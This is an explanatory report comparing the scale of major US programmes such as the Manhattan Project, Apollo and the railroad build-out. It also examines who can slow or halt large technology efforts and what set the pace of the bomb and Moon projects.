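# The largest US government industrial programmes, and whether large technology programmes can be slowed or halted

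## The largest programmes and how their size is compared

The United States government has several times devoted a noticeable share of the national economy to one technical goal. The best-known cases are war production in 1940–45, the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, the Apollo Moon landings and the Interstate highways. Federal research into new sources of energy, which grew quickly after the oil embargo of 1973, also belongs on the list, though few people remember it as a success. Each was a programme, meaning an organised effort with a budget and a goal, whether the government did the work itself or only paid for it.

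Railroads, electric power, and the telephone and fibre-optic networks also cost a great deal, in some cases far more than Apollo. But many owners built them, with no single budget and nobody in overall charge, a kind of construction called a build-out. Whether anyone can slow a large technical effort depends partly on its size and partly on whether it has a budget that somebody can cut.

### Five programmes

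Between 1940 and 1945 the federal government bought enough aircraft, ships, vehicles and ammunition from private manufacturers to occupy much of American industry. Car makers and other civilian firms converted their plants to fill military orders, some willingly and some under compulsion.

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. The Army Corps of Engineers managed it in secret, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico; uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; and plutonium production at Hanford, Washington. Its scientists tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan the next month.

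Apollo was the programme of NASA, the civilian space agency, to land Americans on the Moon and bring them back. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. The first landing came in July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972.

The Interstate highways are a national network of motorways that Congress began to finance on a large scale in 1956. The federal government paid most of the cost, and dozens of state highway departments built the roads. This arrangement makes the network a programme by the definition above, although economists often list it with the build-outs.

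Federal energy research focused mostly on nuclear power until the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Congress then expanded the research to other technologies, and in 1977 consolidated it in a new Department of Energy. Spending peaked in 1980 and fell over the following decade, as did the price of oil.

### What "large" can mean

Most comparisons of these programmes rely on a few published tables. A widely used one is in the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. It lists total costs of $22 billion over five fiscal years for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion over 14 for Apollo, both in 2008 dollars.

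Those figures are in constant dollars, which restate sums from different years in the prices of one year. In the money of the time, the bomb cost $2.2 billion and Apollo $19.4 billion, almost nine times as much. Prices roughly doubled between the two programmes, and after adjusting for that, the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo at about four and a half times the cost of the bomb. The result also depends slightly on the price index. The service uses the index for the whole of GDP (gross domestic product, the country's yearly economic output), whereas the investor Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, uses consumer prices.

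A larger uncertainty is where a programme begins and ends. NASA's own publications contain a second total for Apollo, $25.4 billion before adjusting for inflation, which is nearly a third higher than the first. The Congressional Research Service says the totals probably differ because some analysts include the earliest studies, the Skylab space station, or the joint flight with the Soviet Union in 1975.

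Constant dollars adjust for inflation but not for economic growth. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) puts the railroad construction of the late 19th century at $173 billion in today's money. That is less than twice Apollo's $98 billion, which would be higher at today's prices. But the railroads took more than 2% of national output a year for 20 years, while Apollo took 0.4% in its most expensive year. The US was a much smaller and poorer country when it built the railroads, so a given sum was a much larger commitment.

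The peak-year share of GDP is spending in a programme's most expensive year divided by the country's GDP in that year. This report uses it to show how heavily a programme drew on the labour, steel and savings available at the time. The measure doesn't account for duration, so a programme that spends heavily for two years has the same share as one that keeps up that pace for ten.

A third measure is a programme's share of federal spending, again in the peak year, usually based on outlays, the money the government actually pays out. This measures the programme's political priority relative to everything else in the budget. It is a poor measure of the burden on the economy, because the size of the federal budget has varied greatly over time.

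Workforce is the remaining common measure, and the hardest to use. A count can cover only government staff, or also contractors' employees, or their suppliers' employees as well. It can be the highest number on any one day or the total person-years worked. The Congressional Research Service does not attempt a count, though a good one would arguably be the best measure of a crash programme in wartime, when people are scarcer than money.

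### Apollo's peak year, worked from the raw figures

Some sources put Apollo's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, and others at about 0.8%. The usual explanation is that the higher figure includes all of NASA's spending, but the arithmetic only partly supports this.

In fiscal year 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service, NASA had $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. Both sums go back to NASA's own published chronology of the Apollo spacecraft, and the GDP figure comes from the historical tables of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, then GDP was about $750 billion:

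$$\frac{\$3.0\ \text{billion}}{0.004} = \$750\ \text{billion}$$

Now put the whole agency over the same economy:

$$\frac{\$4.5\ \text{billion}}{\$750\ \text{billion}} = 0.6\%$$

Counting all of NASA therefore closes about half the gap, and rounding does not explain the rest. The published 0.4% could have been rounded from anything between 0.35% and 0.45%, but even at the top of that range the whole agency comes to less than 0.7%. To reach 0.8%, NASA would have needed about $6 billion in the year, a third more than the service reports.

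The remainder has to come from a different total for NASA, probably because of which costs it includes or how it counts a year's spending. An agency's yearly figure can cover its research and development account alone, or construction and staff costs as well. It can also be either the money Congress granted for the year or the money the agency paid out in it. These differ in a fast-growing programme because bills for one year's contracts arrive in the next. Whatever the cause, the 0.8% figure describes the American civil space effort at its height. The Manhattan Project should be compared with the 0.4% figure, which describes the Moon programme.

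### The build-outs

The fullest recent comparison of the construction booms is in *Financing the AI Buildout* by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School. He measures average annual investment as a share of GDP over a whole boom, rather than the share in the peak year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures changed between drafts. In March 2026 he gave the railroads 2.4% for 1865–1890, electrification 1.1% for 1905–1925, the Interstates 1.6% for 1956–1973 and telecoms 0.8% for 1996–2003. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that by September the figure for railroads was 2.24%, for the shorter period 1870–1890, and the figure for telecoms was 1.10%, for the same years as before. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives the September figure for the Interstates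 as "a bit more than 1 per cent". The September version also covers canals, which rank below the railroads, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*.

The telecoms figure rose by more than a third in six months, though the period it covers did not change, which suggests that the estimates are imprecise. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The railroads still seem to rank first, since correcting that omission would only raise their figure, but the order of the Interstates, electrification and telecoms looks very unreliable.

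Averages also hide the peaks of investment booms. Robeco's investor newsletter *Intelligent infrastructure* cites an estimate by the research firm Exante that railroad investment peaked at 6% of GDP in the 1880s, nearly three times Van Nieuwerburgh's average. Comparing his averages with the peak-year shares of Apollo and the Manhattan Project therefore makes the build-outs look smaller than they were.

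The Interstates were entirely public, and state governments paid for a large part of the canals. Private companies built most of the railroads, the electricity grid of 1905–1925 and the telecoms networks of the 1990s. But the western railroads received federal land and credit, and Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) argues that public institutions made it possible for private savings to reach such projects. It argues that people misread American history when they credit the great networks to the government getting out of the way.

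The table's figures for the three federal programmes come from the Congressional Research Service, the yearly averages for the build-outs from Van Nieuwerburgh, and the railroad peak from Exante. The upper limits in the fifth column are based on peak shares, since a programme's average share cannot exceed its peak.

| | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Cost per year, 2008 dollars | Peak-year share of federal outlays | Peak-year share of GDP | Average yearly share of GDP | Who mainly paid |
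|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22bn | $4bn | 1.0% | 0.4% | under 0.4% | Federal government |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98bn | $7bn | 2.2% | 0.4% | under 0.4% | Federal government |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118bn | $3bn | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% or less | Federal government |
| Canals | – | – | – | – | below railroads | States and private investors |
| Railroads, 1870–90 | – | – | – | about 6% | 2.24% | Private investors |
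| Electrification, 1905–25 | – | – | – | – | 1.1% (March draft) | Private investors |
| Interstates, 1956–73 | – | – | – | – | 1.6% (March), just over 1% (September) | Federal government and states |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | – | – | – | – | 1.10% | Private investors |

Energy research had the highest total cost of the three federal programmes, more than five times that of the Manhattan Project, but by far the lowest peak-year share of GDP. Its spending was spread over 35 years and several goals, and in most of those years few people outside the field would have noticed it. Spending surged from 1975 to 1980, to about $7 billion a year at 2008 prices, the same as Apollo's average. It was still a smaller share of GDP than Apollo at its peak, because the economy had grown and because Apollo's spending in 1966, $3.0 billion in the money of the time, was more than double its annual average.

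The Manhattan Project and Apollo tie on share of GDP, yet Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending. The explanation lies in the size of the government. If 0.4% of GDP was 2.2% of outlays in 1966, federal outlays as a whole were about 18% of GDP. The same division for the Manhattan Project gives about 40%, because the government was fighting a world war and the bomb was a small item in a gigantic budget. (The Congressional Research Service dates the bomb's peak to fiscal 1946, which is odd. A government spending 40% of GDP fits the height of the war better than the year in which it ended, so there may be a slip in either the date or one of the shares.)

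That 40% is also the best quick guide to the scale of war production, which is missing from the table because neither source measures it. Not all of the money went on weapons, but most of it served the war, and no other US effort comes near it in scale. The largest peacetime efforts by share of the economy have been build-outs, including both private booms and the publicly funded Interstates. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two examples people usually think of first, were several times smaller than the railroads. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on the construction of AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year over 2025–2032, which would exceed the railroads if it happened in full.

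### Slowing, halting and redirecting

Slowing a programme means reducing its rate of progress, halting it means stopping the work, and redirecting it means using the same people, plants and money for another purpose. Energy research includes an example of each.

Congress slowed much of the Department of Energy's research during the 1980s by letting most of its research budgets fall steadily, though the work continued. It halted the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal company created by a 1980 law to support fuel projects too risky for industry, with another law in 1985. The Congressional Research Service attributes the closure to cheaper energy, environmental objections, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Earlier, in 1974, Congress had redirected the Atomic Energy Commission's work by folding the commission, along with the old Manhattan Project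 plants, into an agency for all kinds of energy research.

Spending is only a rough guide to which of these has happened, because a budget can shrink when the job is nearly done. Funding rose fast and then fell fast in all three of the service's cases, but Apollo's fell largely because NASA had built its rockets and was flying them.

Closing an organisation also may not end the technology it worked on. The Manhattan Project closed in 1946, but the Atomic Energy Commission took over its work that year and the United States went on building nuclear weapons. For people who worry about a technology, a halt has to stop the activity itself.

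### Who can do it

Congress has the firmest control over government programmes. Agencies spend money under appropriations, which are acts of Congress that usually cover one year. Congress can therefore stop a programme without banning it, by refusing to fund it for the next year. It can also refuse to start one. In June 2009 the House of Representatives rejected, by 256 votes to 172, an amendment for a "New Manhattan Project" to make the country energy independent.

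During the original Manhattan Project, Congress had too little information to make much use of this power. When members asked about the project, the Secretary of War discouraged them from asking questions or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department in effect a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the purpose, according to a Congressional Research Service account that draws on later historians and the memoirs of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Congress was in no position to object as the cost rose from a first estimate of about $148 million to some 15 times that.

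A president cannot appropriate money but decides what to ask for and directs the agencies that spend it. Franklin Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb project tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, both without public debate. The agencies have a lesser power over contracts and schedules. Some also license what private firms build, which can be the more important power over a private industry. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave research to one body and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could delay a reactor without a budget vote.

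States have the most influence over projects that need a physical site. They built the Interstates, and they and their local governments control much of the permission, taxation and water supply that a large site needs. IPM reports that in September 2026 Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, issued an order that trimmed tax breaks for data centres and will ask their owners to agree to pay for the energy and water they need. Courts have no money to redirect, but they can stop both public and private projects. They can do so only when somebody brings a case, and usually only until the builder or agency has complied with the law in question.

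Congress cannot use the strongest of these powers against a private build-out, because there is no appropriation to withhold. Palladium points out that the federal government was both financial backer and customer for Apollo but is neither for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI announced at the White House in January 2025. Congress can still tax, regulate or forbid such a project, but each of those requires passing a new law, whereas an appropriation lapses if Congress does nothing.

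The power to withhold money lies instead with companies, shareholders and lenders, and they have often used it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* cites studies that find repeated overinvestment followed by market corrections, from the American canal mania of the 1830s to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Investors rarely make the decision collectively. Each judges the prospects of profit, and the money stops when enough of them change their minds at the same time. Josh Bivens, chief economist of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, told IPM that anything that upset expectations of profit from AI would probably bring "pretty sharp cutbacks". Funding can stop faster this way than through anything Congress does, but no official chooses when it stops or which projects keep their money.

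## What set the pace of the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Congress can stop a programme by refusing it money, but more money doesn't necessarily make a programme go faster. For several years the Manhattan Project and Apollo had almost as much money as their managers could use. They were usually held up by one task that everything else had to wait for. Project managers call the chain of such tasks the critical path, which *Leadership in Projects with New Technology and Uncertainty* (Moschler, 2021) defines as the sequence of activities that determines when the project will be complete. A delay to any task on the path delays the whole project. Tasks off the path can run somewhat late without delaying it, and hurrying them doesn't finish it sooner.

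### The slow start, 1939–41

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that they had split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, a process soon known as fission. Each split released energy and more neutrons, which might split other atoms in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 that such a reaction could be used to build extremely powerful bombs, and that he believed the German government was supporting the research.

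According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt took more than two months to see the adviser carrying the letter. He then set up a Uranium Committee, whose work led to the first $6,000 of funding in February 1940. Private foundations kept paying for most of the research, which physicists did in university laboratories.

Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, thought the committee much too slow, and he was probably right. But the committee had an excuse, because nobody knew whether a bomb could work. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal. A bomb would work only if uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and physicists couldn't test that without an enriched sample. Producing one required the separation methods they were asking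 for money to develop. In 1940 a single electromagnetic separator would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new wartime science organisation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for two reviews in 1941. The first panel reported in May that a bomb was possible, but not before 1945. The second, in July, could not promise any immediate applications. Days later Bush received a draft report from a British group, the MAUD Committee, which had calculated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion. Existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and the committee thought it could be ready in about two years.

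Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October without waiting for his own experts to check them. The experts reported in November that the British were broadly right, although they could narrow the amount of uranium-235 needed only to between two and 100 kilograms. Roosevelt sent back a handwritten OK on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

By then 27 months had passed since Roosevelt's first meeting about Einstein's letter, nearly as long as the 30 months between his final approval of the production plants, in December 1942, and the first bomb test. Fear of a German bomb had been present from the start, so it cannot have set the pace alone. The MAUD report gave officials grounds for believing that a bomb would work and would be ready in time to affect the war, and Pearl Harbor brought the United States into that war.

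### The Army and the competing methods

By the spring of 1942 scientists had four candidate ways of making the explosive material. Three of them separate uranium-235 from the heavier and more common uranium-238. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through membranes with microscopic holes, which the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The electromagnetic method bends a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply. The fourth method would use a "pile", an early nuclear reactor, to turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that also splits and that chemists can extract.

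The scientists in charge couldn't tell which of the four methods would work best, so in May 1942 they recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. This approach, called parallel development, means pursuing several designs at once, or building factories before a design is proven, to save time while accepting waste.

Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over the building of factories, which was not work for a committee of scientists. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a good site in Tennessee until he had studied it further. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days, Groves moved to get the site. In October he told the scientists in Chicago to settle on a design for the pile within a week, saying that a wrong decision was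 better than none and that time was worth more than money.

In November 1942 Groves and his colleagues cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and sent the other methods straight to full-scale plants. DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted for the plutonium work, warned him that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work and that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. On 1 December Groves told the company to start design and construction anyway. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the following afternoon.

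The Manhattan Project built its big uranium plants without pilot plants. For plutonium, DuPont wanted a small trial pile and chemical plant, and built them at Oak Ridge while it was planning the full-size ones at Hanford. Gosling therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that the project eliminated the pilot-plant stage entirely.

### The AAA rating

During the war, a project with enough money could still be delayed because factories had other orders to fill. The government therefore issued priority ratings, which obliged suppliers to fill some orders before others. The highest rating was AAA. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest colleagues, told Groueff (1965), in *Interview with Dr. James Conant*, that getting the AAA rating was one of the Manhattan Project's turning points.

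The Manhattan Project as a whole never had an AAA priority rating. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the work, recorded in its history of priorities that the overall rating was AA-3 from July 1942, the same as for other war construction. It rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 only in July 1944. One reason was that a higher rating would have drawn attention to a secret project. Another was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred construction projects from the AA-1 and AA-2 grades, which they kept for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft and rubber.

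On 26 September 1942, Groves got the authority to put an AAA priority rating on any single item that would not otherwise arrive in time. According to the Manhattan District, nobody else held this power. He needed it early in 1943, when the project wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric and found that about 80% of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 rating. An AA-3 order would have waited behind nearly all of them.

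Between October 1942 and March 1946, the Manhattan District issued AAA certificates for just over $77 million of goods, about 3.5% of what the project spent. But in the five months to February 1945, the District accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA ratings, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army. Conant may well have been right that the rating was a turning point, but it worked by clearing a limited number of blockages.

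### The price of speed

The contractor broke ground for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, known as Y-12, in February 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. Groves had demanded that the first "racetrack", an oval of magnets and 96 vacuum tanks, be running by July. Operators tried to start it between October and December, but tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and had the coils sent back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

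The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was in a worse state. Builders put up its half-mile-long, U-shaped building while nobody could make a good enough membrane for it. In late summer 1943 the project cut the plant's role from producing bomb-grade uranium to producing partly enriched uranium for Y-12, and for a time even that looked doubtful.

Meanwhile, estimates of the material needed for a bomb kept rising. In late 1942 theorists under Robert Oppenheimer concluded that a bomb would take about twice as much as they had thought six months before. In July 1943 Oppenheimer, by then head of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that it would take three times the earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. In 1944, at Oppenheimer's suggestion, he also adopted the Navy's thermal diffusion method of separation. The Navy's plant had 100 columns, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days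 to build one with 2,142.

The cost rose accordingly, from $148 million to $2.2 billion, with most of the increase coming after construction began. When Roosevelt gave his final approval in December 1942, Bush's estimate was $500 million according to Gosling, or $400 million according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) by Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy. The estimate had therefore roughly tripled before construction of the main plants began, and actual spending was four or five times the new figure. Wellerstein calculates that about 80% of the total went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos.

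The Manhattan Project spent some of its money on a backup that it never needed. Graphite successfully slowed the neutrons in the plutonium piles. In case it failed, the project also made heavy water, which does the same job, at three plants in the United States and one in Canada.

The Manhattan Project kept to its schedule far better than to its budget, which it overspent fourfold. In March 1942 Bush thought a bomb possible in 1944. That December he told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and that anything earlier was unlikely. Los Alamos tested one in July 1945. Groves responded to shortfalls by ordering more plant, where a fixed budget would have forced delays.

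An ordinary agency would have had to justify this spending to Congress. Bush had warned Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy, so the early money came from discretionary funds under the president's control. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) lists seven members of Congress whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to tell about the project's general purposes. Groves later claimed in his memoirs that the congressional leaders knew nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum unless they were told only in very general terms.

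Gosling regards this secrecy as an unexpected advantage because it let managers make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. It also caused some delay, because certain jobs at Y-12, where skilled workers were already scarce, required special clearance.

### Which step governed the date of the first bomb

The best evidence on this is the same memorandum, which Groves wrote on 23 April 1945, about three months before the first test. By then the project had two bomb designs. In the gun type, a small cannon inside the bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. In the implosion type, high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. The gun design would not work with plutonium, which emits stray neutrons that would start the reaction too early and cause a fizzle.

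Groves expected the first gun-type bomb around 1 August 1945, the second before the end of the year, and others about every 60 days after that. The Army Air Forces dropped the first on Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves was confident enough in the design not to plan a full-scale test. Copying a trusted design would not have taken the laboratories months, so the wait between bombs must have been for enriched uranium. In April 1945 nearly all of the final product still depended on the Y-12 enrichment plant, because the project was only beginning to feed it with partly enriched material from the other two plants.

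The plutonium bomb is a less simple case because its timing depended on both the design and the supply of plutonium. Groves had hoped for it in late spring, and blamed the delay on scientific difficulties with implosion that his staff had not yet solved. He also wrote that one effect of these difficulties was that each bomb would need more material, and he timed the test for early July because he would have enough plutonium by then. A better implosion design would have needed less plutonium and could probably have been tested sooner. Groves expected a bomb every ten days from late August once the design was ready, so plutonium was coming much faster than uranium-235.

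Labour was short throughout the Manhattan Project, and the shortage delayed the bomb mostly by slowing work at the plants. Planners first designed the town of Oak Ridge for about 13,000 people, but its population reached 75,000. In April 1945 some 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators worked at the Tennessee site, compared with 6,100 people at Los Alamos. A few hundred more skilled electricians in 1943 might well have brought the bomb forward, but only by getting uranium out of the Y-12 plant sooner.

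Production of uranium-235 set the pace for the first bomb dropped in war. Plutonium set the pace for the bomb tested in July, and the amount needed depended on a design that was still unfinished.

### Apollo and its deadline

Groves had no fixed deadline and wanted the bomb as early as possible. Apollo had a deadline from the start. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Only one American had been to space by then, for about 15 minutes.

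The deadline was far enough away for NASA to grow in an orderly way, though still extremely fast. Its total budget was under $1 billion in fiscal 1961 and, by the figures the Congressional Research Service uses, $4.5 billion in 1966. Its staff roughly doubled in the same years, to about 35,000, and its contractors employed about ten times as many people at the peak. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, and Grumman built the lander. NASA set the requirements, supervised the firms and put the pieces together.

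NASA rarely paid for rival designs as Groves did. It considered several ways of reaching the Moon, but in 1962 it chose one, in which a small lander would leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and come back to it. NASA developed the rocket, spacecraft, lander and launch site at the same time, although each depended on the others. This took a lot of coordination, since a heavier lander needed a more powerful rocket, but it avoided building several complete systems and throwing most of them away.

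The biggest time saving probably came from a decision in late 1963 by George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, to fly the first Saturn V with all three stages live. Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top and added the real ones over a series of launches. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, had serious engine trouble, but NASA still put three astronauts on the third, which took them around the Moon that December. With stage-by-stage testing, NASA would have needed several more launches before risking a crew, and the landing would very likely have slipped past 1969.

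On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts who were due to make Apollo's first crewed flight the next month. NASA stopped crewed flights, redesigned the capsule, and did not fly a crew until October 1968, about 20 months later than planned.

The landing almost certainly slipped by less than that. The Saturn V had not yet flown when the fire happened, and the lander first flew, without a crew, in January 1968. Both were on the critical path, and work on them continued while engineers rebuilt the capsule. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969, with five months of the decade left.

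Apollo's spending had already peaked by the time of the fire. Of the $19.4 billion total, the Congressional Research Service attributes $6.4 billion to the Saturn V, $3.7 billion to the command and service modules (the main spacecraft) and $2.2 billion to the lander. Flight operations took $1.6 billion, about 8%. Most of the cost was in designing, building and testing the machines, and that work peaked around 1966. Spending could therefore fall for three years while the programme was still moving towards its goal. The cuts affected later work, including the last planned landings, which NASA cancelled.

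### Energy research and the four factors

After the 1973 oil embargo, the government undertook a large energy research effort that achieved much less. The Congressional Research Service compared this effort with the Manhattan Project and Apollo on the four factors in the table. All amounts are in 2008 dollars.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | A German atomic bomb | Soviet dominance in space | Insecure oil supplies and high prices |
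| Goal | Build a bomb | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | Diverse supply, commercial viability, environmental protection |
| Customer | Government | Government | Private companies and their customers |
| Funding | $22bn in five years | $98bn in 14 years | $40bn in 1975–80; $118bn in 35 years |

Funding is the weakest explanation for the pace of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. At their peak, the energy programmes received $40 billion in six years, almost twice the total cost of the Manhattan Project, though they took a smaller share of the economy than either project. If money had been the main obstacle, the energy programmes should have produced some large, recognisable success in the late 1970s.

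The perceived threat explains why a programme received money better than it explains what the programme achieved. Jimmy Carter told Americans in April 1977 that, apart from preventing war, energy was the greatest challenge the country would face in their lifetimes. Congress funded energy programmes, though not on the scale his words implied. Then a recession reduced demand, and oil prices fell markedly by 1986. Because the threat had consisted of high prices, it ended when they fell, and budgets fell too. Funding did not always follow prices, however. Oil prices rose substantially from 2004 to 2008 without a comparable increase in research funding.

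The clarity of the goal is the most convincing of the four. A bomb test and a Moon landing are events, so everyone could see when the goal had been met. "Clean, affordable and reliable energy" has no clear point of completion, and its aims conflict. Fuel made from American coal, for example, would have reduced dependence on imported oil but caused some air pollution. Managers of energy research couldn't work out a critical path because they had no agreed end point to work back from.

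Apollo had several goals, but only the landing had a deadline, and it usually took priority when the goals conflicted over time or weight. The Congressional Research Service quotes NASA's list of five goals, which includes scientific exploration and American "preeminence in space".

A programme's customer determines what counts as success. The government wanted the bomb and the Moon landing for itself, so neither had to sell at a profit. DuPont built the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar because it was anxious to avoid being accused again of profiting from war. An energy technology, by contrast, could work perfectly and still fail because oil was cheaper. Critics of the large demonstration plants of the late 1970s, which included projects of the failed Synthetic Fuels Corporation, complained that the plants had too little connection to existing research or the market.

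A government customer doesn't guarantee speed, however. Moschler describes the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon first expected to cost $233 billion to develop and buy. By 2021 the figure was $428 billion. The aircraft was due in service in 2010, but in 2021 it was still waiting for approval to enter full production, even though it had plenty of money and a government buyer facing military rivals. Moschler attributes much of the delay to software, but the design also had to serve the Air Force, the Navy and the Marines in three versions. In that respect the F-35 is closer to the energy programme, with its muddled aims, than to Apollo.

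The comparison's basic weakness is that it rests on three cases. The two successes share all four factors, and energy research lacks at least two of them, so nobody can tell from these cases alone how much each factor contributed. Moschler also uses three cases, Apollo, the Hoover Dam and the SR-71 spy plane, to test a different set of factors (leadership, clear requirements, technological maturity and clear objectives). All three projects succeeded, so his cases cannot show whether failed projects had the same qualities.

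His third factor fills a gap in the Congressional Research Service's list. The American bomb effort had a threat and a fairly clear purpose by the end of 1939, but it moved slowly until someone produced a credible calculation that a bomb would work. Apollo started with rockets already in development. The energy programmes included some technologies, such as nuclear fusion, that were far from ready.

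### The objection to "a new Manhattan Project"

The bill behind the "New Manhattan Project" amendment that the House rejected in 2009 had almost nothing in common with the original project except the name. It had seven technical goals, including cheap alternative cars, low-energy buildings, a way to keep radioactive waste harmless for 5,000 years, and a working fusion reaction. It would have awarded cash prizes for progress and set up a commission to recommend steps towards complete energy independence in 20 years.

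Wellerstein objects to calls for a "Manhattan Project" for one cause or another. He says the real project was mainly engineering and construction, carried out by the military, industry and universities together, and that secrecy affected everything about it. Most people who use the phrase mean a big government investment in science. He found that such calls were rare during the Cold War and multiplied after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2013 they appeared almost weekly, for causes including cancer, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

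Wellerstein points out that nobody could have publicly called for the original Manhattan Project, because security officers would have silenced them. Secrecy concealed the project's overruns and its change of purpose, from deterring Germany to bombing Japan. Senior officials never took seriously the Chicago scientists who tried to open a discussion of that change. Secrecy did not even keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only if the threat were comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb.

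The case against using the Manhattan Project as a model is partly a moral argument about what it produced, which has no bearing on speed. The practical argument is stronger. Groves could double a plant in response to one bad estimate because few people outside the project knew enough to object. A new programme with public hearings, annual budgets and competitive bidding would not reproduce those conditions. Nostalgic accounts also overlook that the project spent 80% of its budget on two industrial sites, which makes it a poor model for a research fund.

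Wellerstein probably makes secrecy sound more essential to speed than it was. Apollo was public from Kennedy's speech onwards, Congress voted on its budget every year, and it met its deadline. It may have been able to work under that scrutiny because it had eight years and no secret weapon to hide. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* points out that the term "Manhattan Project" properly covers only the weapons-production programme that began in late 1942. That excludes the three earlier years of slow research, so it makes the whole effort look quicker than it was.

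### What money could hurry

Both programmes could readily use money to add capacity and do work in parallel. The Manhattan Project paid for three large plants when planners expected at least one of the methods to fail, and for a bigger Y-12 when the physicists tripled their estimate. Apollo paid thousands of firms to work on different parts of the same machine at the same time.

Extra resources were much less effective when nobody yet knew how to solve the problem. Groves ordered a crash programme on the K-25 membrane in early 1944, but the plant was still in trouble that summer. No budget would have made it practical to copy the separator of 1940, which would have taken 27,000 years to make one gram. Making a gram a day would have required almost ten million of them. By early 1943 Lawrence's laboratory had improved the method so much that engineers planned to get 100 grams a day from about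 2,000 units, though output never quite reached that level. The improvement came from experiments, most of which had to be done one after another.

Some delays were physical. Uranium spent about three months in the Hanford piles, then several weeks under water while the most intense radioactivity died down, before chemists could start extracting the plutonium. More piles would have produced more plutonium but would not have shortened the wait.

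Managers could shorten testing by taking more risk. Groves did so by skipping pilot plants, and lost months to faults that a pilot plant might have revealed. Mueller also did so with the Saturn V, and it worked. Managers could not shorten the 1967 fire investigation in this way, because its purpose was to find out which risks had been too great.

Some of what the bomb project needed was in use elsewhere. The coils for Y-12's magnets would have taken thousands of tons of copper that the Army wanted for shells, so the Manhattan District borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury and used that instead. Early in 1944 Los Alamos wanted 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. The District's staff heard that the Navy was cancelling contracts at the Brewster aircraft factory on Long Island. They posted an officer inside to stop anyone else from taking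 its machine tools, and had Army trucks ready to drive them to New Mexico as soon as the Navy agreed.

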